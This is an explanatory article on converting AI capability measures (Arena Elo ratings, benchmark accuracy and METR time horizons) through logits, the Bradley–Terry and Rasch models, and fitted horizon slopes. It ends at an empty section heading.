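# Converting between Elo ratings, benchmark accuracy and time horizons of AI models

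## What Elo ratings, benchmark accuracy and time horizons report

Elo ratings, benchmark accuracy and time horizons are three common measures of an AI model's capability. An Elo rating summarises the results of head-to-head comparisons, which are games in chess and people's choices of the better of two answers on the best-known AI leaderboards. Benchmark accuracy is the share of a fixed set of questions or tasks that a model gets right. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs for it, at which a model succeeds with a stated probability, usually one half.

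Elo ratings are reported in points, benchmark accuracy in percentages and time horizons in hours, but all three are based on a model's chance of success. Elo ratings reflect the chance of winning a comparison, accuracy the chance of answering a question correctly, and time horizons the chance of finishing a task of a given length. A gain on one measure might therefore be converted into a gain on another, and the logit is the natural unit for the conversion.

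### Odds and logits

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. An AI model that succeeds 80% of the time has odds of 80/20, or 4. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, here about 1.39. Adding 1 to the logit always multiplies the odds by about 2.72.

| Chance of success | Odds | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 67% (two in three) | 2 | 0.69 |
| 73% | 2.7 | 0.99 |
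| 80% | 4 | 1.39 |
| 88% | 7.3 | 1.99 |
| 95% | 19 | 2.94 |

Below 50% the same values return with a minus sign, so a 20% chance is −1.39 logits.

Logits are useful because percentages bunch up near 0 and 100. An AI model at 90% cannot gain 30 points, however much it improves, while one at 50% can. In the table, the first logit above an even chance adds 23 percentage points, the second 15, and the third only about 7. Going from 50% to 51% raises the odds by 4%, whereas going from 98% to 99% halves the number of failures and roughly doubles the odds, which is a step nearly 18 times as large in logits. This doesn't mean that the AI model has improved 18 times as much, but treating the two steps as equal because both are one point is also an assumption, and usually a worse one.

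A score of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite logit to convert. A perfect score shows only that the benchmark was too easy for the AI model.

### Who publishes each measure, and from what data

Arpad Elo devised his rating system for the United States Chess Federation, which adopted it in 1960. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the result. Under the usual formula, a player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score 64% against them, and a player rated 200 points above is expected to score 76%, with a draw counting as half a win. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

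Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, runs the most often quoted AI leaderboard. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two anonymous AI models, and votes for one. Around September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had an Arena text score of 1506, and gpt-oss-20b, a small, cheap model from OpenAI, had 1317. Under the Elo formula, this 189-point gap means that voters should prefer Claude Fable 5 about three times in four.

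Arena's ratings are, strictly speaking, Elo-type scores. Chess federations adjust a rating as results come in, whereas Arena fits all its votes together with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that gives each contestant one strength and predicts the outcome of each pairing from the two strengths. A rating can also shift slightly without any change to the AI model, because Arena sometimes changes how it calculates the scores. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chat sessions that it had turned into two-way contests. It found that those voters favoured the answer on the left, and that an AI model had an advantage when its own maker had supplied the earlier turns of the conversation. Arena added a correction for each and warned that scores might shift slightly.

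Many people publish benchmark accuracies, since anyone with a set of tasks and a way to grade them can produce one. For example, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) reported on 2 September, on the website of the web application toolkit Ruby on Rails, that Claude Fable 5.1 had succeeded in 58 of 63 runs, or 92%. The runs covered only 21 tasks, and the model solved 20 of them at least once. Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, had succeeded in 57 runs.

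Raw counts are useful whenever a publisher gives them. One extra success in 63 adds 1.6 percentage points anywhere in the range, but in logits, going from 57 to 58 successes adds 0.20 and going from 31 to 32 adds 0.06. A single lucky run therefore distorts a conversion about three times as much near the top of this benchmark, where the leading AI models now score, as it would near the middle.

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has done most of the work on time horizons. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time humans typically take on tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to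 attempt its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For tasks without a reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate or a time from its own quality checks. It then runs an AI model six times on each task, fits a curve that predicts the model's success from human time, and finds the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

METR published its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in a press account of the update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, that the newest AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about one working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. The new task set includes far longer tasks than the old one, but Faisal notes that most of the human completion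 times in the new set are estimates.

METR needed harder tasks because its old set no longer had enough tasks that were difficult for the newest models. It had warned that estimates above 16 hours on that set were unreliable, but estimates well below 16 hours were already uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three doublings.

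People misread time horizons more than the other two measures. A two-hour horizon means that an AI model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take humans two hours. It does not mean that the model works for two hours; METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. Nor is two hours the length of the longest task the model can do, although Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* uses nearly those words before describing the method correctly. The success rate is an average over tasks on which the model's reliability varies widely. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on around a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

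A time horizon also depends on the tasks used to measure it. METR's tasks are mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity problems with clear criteria for success. Its human times are for competent people who are new to the project, such as freelancers. Someone who already knew the code would often be quicker.

### The constant and the zero point

A temperature in Fahrenheit is the Celsius temperature multiplied by 1.8, plus 32. The 1.8 is a conversion constant, the size of one Celsius degree in Fahrenheit degrees. The 32 is needed because the two scales have different zero points. If the weather warms by 10 degrees Celsius, it warms by 18 degrees Fahrenheit. The 32 doesn't affect the change because it is added to both the earlier and later readings and cancels out.

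The same holds for AI models. Suppose, for illustration, that every 100 Elo points corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon. If the best AI models were gaining 300 points a year, their horizons would be doubling every four months. Converting a growth rate in this way requires only the number of Elo points per doubling, not any model's horizon. Converting a particular rating into a horizon, such as 1500 into ten hours, also requires an anchor, such as another AI model whose rating and horizon are both known.

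Elo ratings are especially easy to misread because whoever runs the ratings chooses the average. In April 2018 the chess player Tatev Abrahamyan had a rating of 2366 with the world federation and 2473 with the American one, a 107-point gap that came from the different scales. Ratings on AI leaderboards differ in the same way. Doroshenko, whose newsletter tracks new benchmark scores, listed Claude Fable 5 at 1665 on Arena's code board, 1510 on text, 1495 on documents and 1307 on vision. The vision score was the lowest of the four but ranked second out of 131, while the documents score ranked fifth out of 29. Each board has its own rating pool (the set of AI models whose mutual results determine the ratings), so a rating can be compared only with others from the same pool.

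A time horizon is based on something more tangible, human working time, but estimates of that time can be wrong. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis while treating the human times as uncertain. A systematic error in those times as large as the ordinary variation between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the attempts in which humans failed raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

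This is expected, because if every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor and the doubling time doesn't change. An error that grew or shrank with the length of the task would distort the doubling time. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have had stronger people on the harder tasks, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are relative to short ones. Testing for this requires data that METR has not released.

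Confusing an error in the zero point with an error in the growth rate can lead to wrong conclusions about AI progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) examines time horizons that other people had extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reported for its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. If those ratios held steady, they would affect only the zero point, not forecasts of the growth rate. Naam also observes a more serious problem. OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the conversion implied, which no shift of the zero point can explain. Either the conversion constant does not carry over to real office work, or the two sets of tasks require different abilities.

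### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The arithmetic a measure allows depends on its type of scale. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race, where the winner may lead by a second or an hour. On an interval scale, equal steps mean equal amounts. Celsius is the usual example, since one more degree is always the same amount hotter, and *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) uses it to explain what a chart of AI progress would need. But 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, because 0 °C is only the freezing point of water. The Kelvin scale is a ratio scale because it starts at absolute zero. The same two temperatures are 293 K and 283 K, a difference of under 4%.

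Elo ratings are at best an interval scale. A lead of 100 points predicts the same expected score, 64%, anywhere in the pool, but the ratio of two ratings, such as 1500 to 1000, has no meaning because adding the same number to every rating would change no prediction. A percentage score is a ratio scale for counting correct answers, but it is safer to treat it as ordinal when measuring ability, since a rise from 50% to 60% is 0.4 logits and a rise from 85% to 95% is 1.2.

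Time horizons can be confusing because they are measured in hours, which are a ratio scale. A four-hour task takes a person twice as long as a two-hour task, but an AI model with a four-hour horizon is not necessarily twice as capable as one with a two-hour horizon, and successive doublings are not necessarily equal steps in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that getting from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. Lewis goes further and holds that no existing measure of AI capability is a true interval scale.

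### A gain of 100 Elo points

Suppose a company announces that its new AI model has gained 100 Elo points. What would that be in accuracy, or in hours?

According to Doroshenko's newsletter, Claude Fable 5 took first place on Arena's code leaderboard, 98 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.7. A gain of 100 points multiplies the odds of winning a vote by 1.78. If we make the simplest assumption, that it also multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.78, an AI model at 50% on a benchmark would rise to 64%, one at 80% would rise to 88%, and one at 95% would rise to 97%. Even under this assumption, the gain in percentage points depends on the starting score, so any conversion has to state that score.

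The starting point matters less for time horizons, because the answer would be a multiple (such as "one and a half times as long") rather than a number of hours. Calculating that multiple requires knowing how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The more slowly it falls, the more a given gain in ability lengthens the time horizon.

The question is well posed, then, if somebody supplies the constant and has reason to think that votes and graded tasks depend on the same ability. It also has to name the leaderboard. On Arena's text leaderboard in about September, Claude Fable 5 led the older Claude Opus 4.6 by one point.

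## Writing the three measures as one logistic model

One equation describes Elo ratings, benchmark scores and time horizons. It says that the logit of the probability of success equals ability minus difficulty. In a head-to-head contest, the difficulty is the opponent's ability. On a benchmark, each question has its own difficulty, and for a time horizon, a task's difficulty rises with the time a human needs to complete it. The equation comes from chess and from school reading tests. We can see most of the ways a conversion can go wrong from the algebra, before collecting any data.

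### Strengths, odds and Elo points

Chess tournaments rank players by games won. In *The calculation of the results of a tournament* (1928), the mathematician Ernst Zermelo pointed out that this count gives a fair order but a poor measure of strength. He imagined a master and twenty beginners who all play one another once. The master wins 20 games and the beginners average 9.5, so by that count the master is about twice as good as a beginner, no matter how badly the beginners play.

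Zermelo instead gave each player a positive number s, the player's strength, and assumed that chances of winning are in proportion to strength:

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

The odds that A beats B are then s_A / s_B. Zermelo chose the strengths that make the observed results as probable as possible, a method now called maximum likelihood. With these strengths, each player's expected number of wins in the games they played equals their actual number of wins, so the method also works for unfinished tournaments.

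Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently arrived at the same equation in 1952, and it is now named after them. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, credits Zermelo with proposing it first. In Bradley's example, tasters compared four versions of a product, but nobody compared version 3 with version 4. The fitted strengths are 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 62% of tasters would prefer version 3 to version 4. This prediction is possible because tasters had compared both with versions 1 and 2. Without some chain of comparisons between two groups of products, or of AI models, the data don't determine how strong one group is relative to the other.

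Taking natural logarithms turns the ratio into a difference. If ability θ is ln s, then

logit P(A beats B) = θ_A − θ_B

or, written as a probability, P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_A − θ_B))). This is the logistic curve.

An Elo rating expresses the same ability in different units. It equals 400 times the base-10 logarithm of strength, plus a constant. A base-10 logarithm is the natural logarithm divided by 2.3026, so one logit is 400 / 2.3026, or 173.7 Elo points.

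| Odds that A beats B | Chance | Gap in logits | Gap in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.78 to 1 | 64% | 0.58 | 100 |
| 2 to 1 | 67% | 0.69 | 120 |
| 2.72 to 1 | 73% | 1 | 174 |
| 4 to 1 | 80% | 1.39 | 241 |
| 10 to 1 | 91% | 2.30 | 400 |

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks Elo should have used players' strengths directly instead of converting them to a logarithmic scale. In a reply to the blog post *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, Ord pictures a game in which each player puts a number of tickets equal to their strength into a hat, and one ticket drawn at random decides the winner. Elo's version adds three arbitrary constants: the base 10, the multiplier 400, and the offset of about 1200 that keeps ratings positive. Ord calls the natural scale multiplicative. In measurement terms, strengths form a ratio scale, because the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of winning.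 Steady progress in Elo points is therefore exponential progress in strength, and a line of AI models that gains 120 points a year doubles its strength every year.

Bradley and Terry instead recommended judging differences on the logarithms of the strengths, in a passage quoted in *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* (2000). Strengths and their logarithms give the same predictions, but logarithms are more convenient for conversions because multiplying a strength by a factor adds a constant to its logarithm.

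The logistic curve is an assumption, and the normal distribution has been an alternative from the start. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone modeled how people compare things such as samples of handwriting. He supposed that each sample makes a somewhat different impression every time a judge looks at it, and that the judge picks whichever sample makes the better impression at that moment. He defined the scale so that these impressions follow a normal distribution. Arpad Elo's original tables also used the normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 200 points for one player's performance.

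The logistic and normal curves give very similar results for close contests, as Bradley reports they do in practice, but different results for lopsided ones. If A beats B two times in three, and B beats C two times in three, both curves predict that A will beat C about 80% of the time. If A beats B nine times in ten, and B beats C nine times in ten, the logistic curve predicts that C will win one in 82 games against A, while the normal curve predicts one in 193. A conversion that rests on very high or very low success rates therefore depends heavily on the link function, the assumed curve that converts an ability gap into a probability.

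### Updating after each game, or fitting all results at once

Chess federations do not solve for everyone's strength whenever somebody plays. Elo's rule adjusts a rating from the latest result:

new rating = old rating + K × (S − E)

Here S is the actual score (1 for a win, ½ for a draw, 0 for a loss), E is the expected score, 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)), and K sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose K is 32 and a player rated 1500 beats one rated 1600. The winner's expected score was 0.36, so the winner gains 32 × 0.64, or about 20 points, and the loser drops by the same amount. If the higher-rated player had won, the ratings would have changed by only about 12 points.

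Updating ratings after each game makes them depend on the order of the games. Suppose two players start at 1500, play each other twice and win one game each. After the first game the winner has 1516 and the loser 1484. In the second game the first winner is the favourite and so loses 17.5 points instead of 16. The first winner ends at 1498.5 and the second winner at 1501.5. A fit to both results together would give the two players equal ratings.

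This trade-off is reasonable for chess players. They improve and decline, so recent games deserve more weight, and anyone can do the calculation with a pocket calculator. An AI model with fixed weights doesn't change between contests, so all its results should count equally. That is a good reason to fit all the votes together, as Arena does.

Changing a rating in the direction of S − E makes the observed result more probable, so each Elo update is a small step towards the maximum-likelihood solution. But with a fixed K the steps never get smaller, and the rating keeps fluctuating around the solution. Fitted ratings are therefore the better input for a conversion. However, Mark Glickman points out in an introduction to Zermelo's paper that the fit has trouble with players who have won or lost every game. An AI model that won every game would get an infinite rating, just as a perfect benchmark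 score has no finite logit.

### Replacing the opponent with a question

In 1951 the Danish Ministry of Social Affairs wanted to know how 125 former pupils with serious reading difficulties had progressed over their school years. The statistician Georg Rasch took on the task, but the pupils had read harder texts as they improved, so their error counts at different ages were not comparable (*On Specific Objectivity*, 1977). Evaluators of AI models have the same problem when they replace a benchmark that has become too easy.

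For tests with right and wrong answers, Rasch (1961), in *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology*, proposed that the odds of a correct answer are the person's ability multiplied by the question's easiness. Dividing by difficulty amounts to the same thing as multiplying by easiness, which gives

P(correct) = strength / (strength + difficulty)

This is Zermelo's equation with a question in place of the opponent. In logits, with b for the logarithm of the difficulty, it becomes

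logit P(correct) = θ − b

An AI model whose ability equals a question's difficulty, b, has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. One could also give the question an Elo rating of 173.7 × b plus the usual constant, and treat each attempt as a game between the model and the question.

Rasch cared more about a property that comes with the curve than about the curve itself. A comparison between two people, Rasch argued, should not depend on which questions they answered, and a comparison between two questions should not depend on who answered them. Rasch later named this requirement "specific objectivity", but saw its importance only after a conversation in 1959 with the economist Ragnar Frisch, who kept returning to one step in the algebra. In that step, according to *On Specific Objectivity*, the person's ability dropped out of a formula for comparing two texts.

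### Turning a graded test into a contest

The same kind of cancellation connects benchmarks to Elo ratings. Let AI models A and B attempt one question of difficulty b, independently of each other, with chances of success p_A and p_B. The chance that only A succeeds is p_A(1 − p_B), and the chance that only B succeeds is p_B(1 − p_A). When exactly one of them succeeds, the odds that it was A are therefore

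p_A(1 − p_B) / [p_B(1 − p_A)]

which is A's odds of success divided by B's. Under the Rasch model these are exp(θ_A − b) and exp(θ_B − b), so the result is

exp(θ_A − b) / exp(θ_B − b) = exp(θ_A − θ_B)

The difficulty term cancels, leaving the Bradley–Terry equation. Here, the grading of each question determines which model wins. The odds that one model beats the other are the same on every question, so an evaluator can pool the counts from a whole benchmark.

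Suppose that two AI models, A and B, answer the same 1,000 questions. A alone solves 120, B alone solves 60, and they both solve or both miss the other 820. On the 180 questions where they differ, the odds are 2 to 1 in A's favor, so A is ahead by 0.69 logits, or 120 Elo points. The estimate depends only on those 180 questions, so its 95% interval is wide, from about 65 to 175 points.

Independence matters here because shared failures exaggerate the gap between the models. If A solves a question 60% of the time and B 50%, and their attempts are independent, A alone succeeds 30% of the time and B alone 20%, so the odds are 1.5 to 1. If a flaky test server makes them fail together more often, so that both succeed in 40% of attempts rather than 30%, A alone succeeds 20% of the time and B alone 10%. The odds rise to 2 to 1, although neither model's success rate has changed.

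A more common error has the opposite effect. Someone who wants Elo ratings from benchmark results may count every shared success and shared failure as a draw, worth half a win to each side. A's average score then works out as

½ + ½(p_A − p_B)

and the difficulty no longer cancels. Take two AI models one logit apart, a true gap of 174 Elo points. On a question whose difficulty lies midway between their abilities, A succeeds 62% of the time and B 38%. A's score with draws is also 62%, which converts to 87 points. On a much harder question, four logits above B's ability, A succeeds 4.7% of the time and B 1.8%. A's score is then 51.5%, or 10 points.

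This method preserves the most of the gap between the two models when a question's difficulty is midway between their abilities. In that case p_B equals 1 − p_A, so A's score equals p_A, and the logit of p_A is half the gap. At any other difficulty, p_A and p_B are closer together and the score is lower. Counting ties as half a win therefore removes at least half of the gap, and nearly all of it on a benchmark full of very easy or very hard questions.

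By the late 1920s, chess tournaments counted a draw as half a win. Zermelo did the same by doubling the number of games and treating each draw as one win and one loss. This doesn't change what a rating means within chess, because the rating predicts a score that includes draws. But it causes problems when someone applies the same conversion constant to ratings with many ties and ratings with few.

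### Why the logit of a benchmark score is not ability

For a single question, the logit of the success rate rises one for one with ability. A benchmark score averages success rates over many questions, and the logit of that average generally differs from the average of the individual logits.

For example, a benchmark might have two questions, with difficulties −2 and +2. An AI model with ability 0 answers the first correctly 88% of the time and the second 12%, for an average of 50%. With ability 1, it answers them correctly 95% and 27% of the time, for an average of 61%. Ability rises by one logit, but the logit of the average score rises by only 0.45, because the model already answered the easy question correctly most of the time and still usually gets the hard one wrong.

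The error always has this sign. The slope of the logistic curve at a success rate p is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and falls on either side. When questions differ in difficulty, their success rates differ too, and the average slope is lower than the slope at the average success rate. So under the Rasch model, the change in the logit of accuracy is a lower bound on the change in ability, and the two are equal only if all questions are equally difficult.

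Many benchmarks contain questions that range from trivial to nearly impossible. Suppose that the difficulties are spread evenly from a lowest value b₁ to a highest value b₂, a width of w logits. The accuracy is the average of the logistic curve over that range, and its slope comes out as

change in accuracy per logit = [P(easiest) − P(hardest)] / w

where the two probabilities are the AI model's chances on the easiest and the hardest question. As long as the model nearly always solves the easiest and hardly ever solves the hardest, the bracket is close to 1 and the slope is simply 1/w. Raw accuracy is then linear in ability, and its logit is not. Each logit of ability brings the same number of new questions within reach. With difficulties spread over ten logits, each logit adds about ten percentage points.

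| Ability | Accuracy, two questions (−2 and +2) | Logit of that accuracy | Accuracy, difficulties spread evenly from −5 to +5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 61.1% | 0.45 | 59.8% |
| 2 | 74.1% | 1.05 | 69.5% |
| 3 | 86.2% | 1.83 | 78.7% |
| 4 | 93.9% | 2.74 | 86.9% |
| 5 | 97.6% | 3.70 | 93.1% |

The last column departs from a straight line once ability is within about two logits of the hardest question's difficulty. The steps in the logit column instead grow from 0.45 towards 1 as both questions become easy. The logit therefore tracks gains in ability better near the top of a benchmark than in the middle, provided that the answer key is correct.

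These differences can change a conversion substantially. A gain of 100 Elo points raises accuracy from 50% to 64%, as calculated earlier, only if all the questions are equally difficult. If their difficulties are spread evenly over ten logits, the same gain raises accuracy only to about 56%. Conversely, a rise from 50% to 60% corresponds to 70 Elo points if the questions are equally difficult and about 176 if their difficulties are spread this way, so the two percentages alone do not determine the Elo difference.

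This can be corrected by estimating each question's difficulty from the results of many AI models, then finding the ability at which the expected number of correct answers equals the actual number. For the two questions above, a score of 61% then gives the original ability of 1. The total score is enough for this because, as Rasch showed, when two test-takers answer the same questions, which ones they got right adds no information about their abilities beyond the number correct. When nobody has published results for individual questions, a fair approach is to convert the score under both a narrow and a wide spread of difficulties and report the range.

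### Guessing and wrong answer keys

The Rasch model lets the chance of success approach zero on hard questions and one on easy ones, but on real benchmarks it often levels off above zero and below one. On multiple-choice questions with four options, an AI model that knows nothing still scores 25% on average by guessing. If the answer key is wrong for 5% of the questions, an AI model that always gives the true answer scores 95%.

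Both can be handled with a floor c and a ceiling d:

observed accuracy = c + (d − c) × p

where p is the share of questions to which the AI model knows the answer. Turning the equation round gives the correction:

p = (observed accuracy − c) / (d − c)

On four-option questions with an error-free answer key, a score of 40% becomes (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 20%, which lowers the logit from −0.41 to −1.39. On free-form questions with a 5% error rate in the key, the floor is zero and the ceiling is 0.95, so a score of 90% becomes 94.7% and 94% becomes 98.9%. The correction triples the gain from 90% to 94%, from 0.55 logits to 1.65.

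This sensitivity is a reason for caution when converting scores near the ceiling. A score of 94% gives corrected odds of 94 to 1 if the answer key is wrong for 5% of the questions, but 47 to 1 if it is wrong for 4%, a difference of 120 Elo points. Some AI models may also have seen the faulty key in training and learned its mistakes. They can then score above the supposed ceiling, where the formula gives negative odds, which are meaningless. Finding and removing the bad questions is much safer than correcting for them.

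The corrected percentage is still an average over questions of different difficulty, so the averaging problem remains. Guessing also distorts comparisons based on questions that only one of two AI models answers correctly. On a four-option question of difficulty 2, models with abilities 1 and 0 succeed 45% and 34% of the time, including lucky guesses. When only one of them succeeds, the odds that it is the stronger model imply an ability gap of 0.47 logits instead of 1.

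### Discrimination, and what the data cannot fix

So far one unit of ability has bought one logit on every question. The two-parameter model drops this assumption and gives each question a discrimination a as well as a difficulty:

logit P(correct) = a(θ − b)

On a question with a discrimination of 2, an extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by 7.4, compared with 2.7 for a discrimination of 1. A low discrimination means that success depends largely on things other than the ability being measured, such as whether an AI model's training data happened to include an obscure fact.

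When exactly one of two AI models, A and B, solves a question, the odds that it was A are now exp(a(θ_A − θ_B)). The question's difficulty still cancels but its discrimination a doesn't, so the size of the gap between the models depends on which questions the evaluator chose, which Rasch wanted to rule out.

All three measures take the same form when the equation includes a discrimination parameter. The last row uses the horizon slope β, the number of logits lost when the natural logarithm of human time rises by one.

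| Measure | Logit of success | What stands in for difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | (R_A − R_B) / 173.7 | the opponent's rating |
| One benchmark question | a(θ − b) | the question's fitted difficulty |
| Time horizon | β(ln horizon − ln human time) | the logarithm of human time |

As with Elo ratings, adding the same number to every ability and difficulty doesn't change any prediction, so data can't determine this shift and researchers have to fix it by convention. Zermelo made the strengths in a worked example add up to 100, Bradley made them add up to 1, and Thurstone placed one of the samples at zero.

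The second freedom is the choice of unit, since doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination leaves all predictions unchanged. The Rasch model fixes the unit by setting every discrimination to 1, and Elo ratings fix it by making a 400-point difference correspond to odds of ten to one.

Because of the stretch, a ratio on Ord's scale, such as "twice as strong", applies only to a particular kind of contest. Suppose that A beats B in two games out of three, so that A is twice as strong. If they instead play matches, which go to whoever first leads by two games, A's odds of winning a match are the square of its odds of winning a game, or 4 to 1. The Bradley–Terry model fits the matches as well as it fits the games, but A now counts as four times as strong as B and the Elo gap has doubled from 120 points to 241, even though neither player has changed.

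Conversions need only the ratios of discriminations, which data can determine and which don't depend on the units chosen for ability. Suppose the same AI models take two tests of the same ability, and each gain of one logit on the first test's questions goes with a gain of half a logit on the second's. Then the second test has half the discrimination of the first, and that ratio is the conversion constant between the two tests.

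## Fitting a time horizon and reading the 80% horizon from its slope

For time horizons, discrimination is the horizon slope β, which METR estimates together with the horizon. The slope determines how much longer the horizon gets when an AI model gains one logit, and how far the 80% horizon falls below the 50% horizon. METR publishes both horizons. Small choices in the fitting procedure can change the slope a lot, so anyone who uses it in a conversion should know how METR estimates it.

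### From tasks to a fitted curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the paper that introduced the time horizon, used 170 tasks from three collections. The 66 shortest, called SWAA (software atomic actions), take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. One example is identifying which of four files is a shell script. METR wrote the SWAA tasks because GPT-3 scored zero on everything longer. Another 97 tasks come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that take between one minute and 30 hours. One of these, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, takes nine minutes. The remaining seven are machine learning research problems from RE-Bench, and METR rates each at eight hours. METR (2026) later enlarged the set to 228 tasks, mostly by adding more of HCAST.

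METR uses the geometric mean to average the human times for a task because those times are roughly log-normal. A few people take several times as long as the rest, and the geometric mean gives those slow attempts less influence than an ordinary average, which would make the times about 25% longer.

Each of the AI model's attempts at a task, about eight in the 2025 paper, counts as a success or a failure. Some tasks produce a score instead, so METR needs a pass mark. On HCAST, this is the score that the human testers were trying to reach, and on RE-Bench it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. When Kwa and colleagues used the raw scores instead, the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from about one hour to nearly two, because averaging half marks is easier than reaching the pass mark on half the attempts.

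Many tasks are variations on one another, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, and an AI model that can do one can often do the rest. METR groups such tasks into families and gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

The last step before the error bars is a logistic regression, which fits the equation

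logit P(success) = β(ln h − ln t)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the AI model's 50% horizon and β is its slope. The regression finds the maximum-likelihood values of h and β, taking the weights into account.

METR's fit differs from the two-parameter model for benchmark questions in two ways. First, METR sets a task's difficulty equal to the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it, instead of estimating it from AI results. One AI model's horizon therefore doesn't depend on which other AI models METR has tested, whereas an Elo rating depends on the rest of the pool. Second, METR fits a separate slope for each AI model, whereas the two-parameter model fits one for each question.

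METR calculates its error bars with a bootstrap. Each round draws task families at random, some more than once and others not at all, then tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks, and fits the curve again. Kwa and colleagues ran 10,000 rounds. The resulting intervals are wide. In a note on the method's limitations for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 as 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and says he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5. According to ErnestScribbler, the interval would be 14% wider if it also covered errors in the human times.

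Ratios between horizons are somewhat more certain than the horizons themselves. If METR happened to choose easy tasks at some length, every AI model's horizon comes out too long, and dividing one horizon by another cancels part of the error. This helps with conversions, since restating a gain requires only the ratio.

### The horizon at other success rates

The fitted equation gives a horizon for any success rate p. Setting the chance of success to p and solving for the human time takes three lines:

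ln(p / (1 − p)) = β(ln h − ln t)

ln t = ln h − (1/β) ln(p / (1 − p))

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For p = 0.8, the bracketed term is 1/0.8 − 1, or ¼. The 80% horizon is therefore h × (¼)^(1/β), and the 50% horizon is 4^(1/β) times as long.

| Horizon slope β | Logits lost per doubling of human time | Success on tasks half as long as the horizon | 50% horizon divided by 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
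| 0.56 | 0.39 | 60% | 12 |
| 0.74 | 0.51 | 63% | 6.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.69 | 67% | 4 |
| 1.5 | 1.04 | 74% | 2.5 |

An AI model with a 50% horizon of four hours thus has an 80% horizon of about 20 minutes if its slope is 0.56 and about 95 minutes if its slope is 1.5. The slope is hard to estimate because METR has few tasks at any one length and, as the third column shows, slopes of 0.56 and 1.0 predict success rates only seven percentage points apart on tasks half as long as the 50% horizon.

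The formula also works in reverse, so anyone with a published pair of horizons can recover the slope:

β = ln 4 / ln(50% horizon / 80% horizon)

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies slopes between about 0.8 and 1.0. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR first published horizons of 59 and 15 minutes, so the slope was about 1.0. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites METR's March 2026 figures for the same model as about 55 and 20 minutes, which gives a slope of about 1.4. The 50% horizon fell by about 7%, while the slope rose by more than a third.

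The 80% horizon comes from the same two numbers as the 50% horizon, so it isn't a separate measurement of reliability. Kwa points out that, oddly, an AI model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at tasks it usually fails. Extra successes on very long tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve reaches 80% at a shorter task length, even if the model does as well as before on short tasks.

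Results at one task length can also distort the 50% horizon. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on roughly 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours, yet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The model had solved no tasks of two to four hours, and those failures lowered the whole fitted curve.

There is no good reason to believe the 99% horizon that the formula gives. It would be 1/99 of the 50% horizon with a slope of 1.0, and about 1/500 with a slope of 0.74. Kwa estimates that measuring it properly would take around 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no AI model could reach 99% at any length, and every 99% horizon would be zero.

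### The effect of easy tasks on the slope

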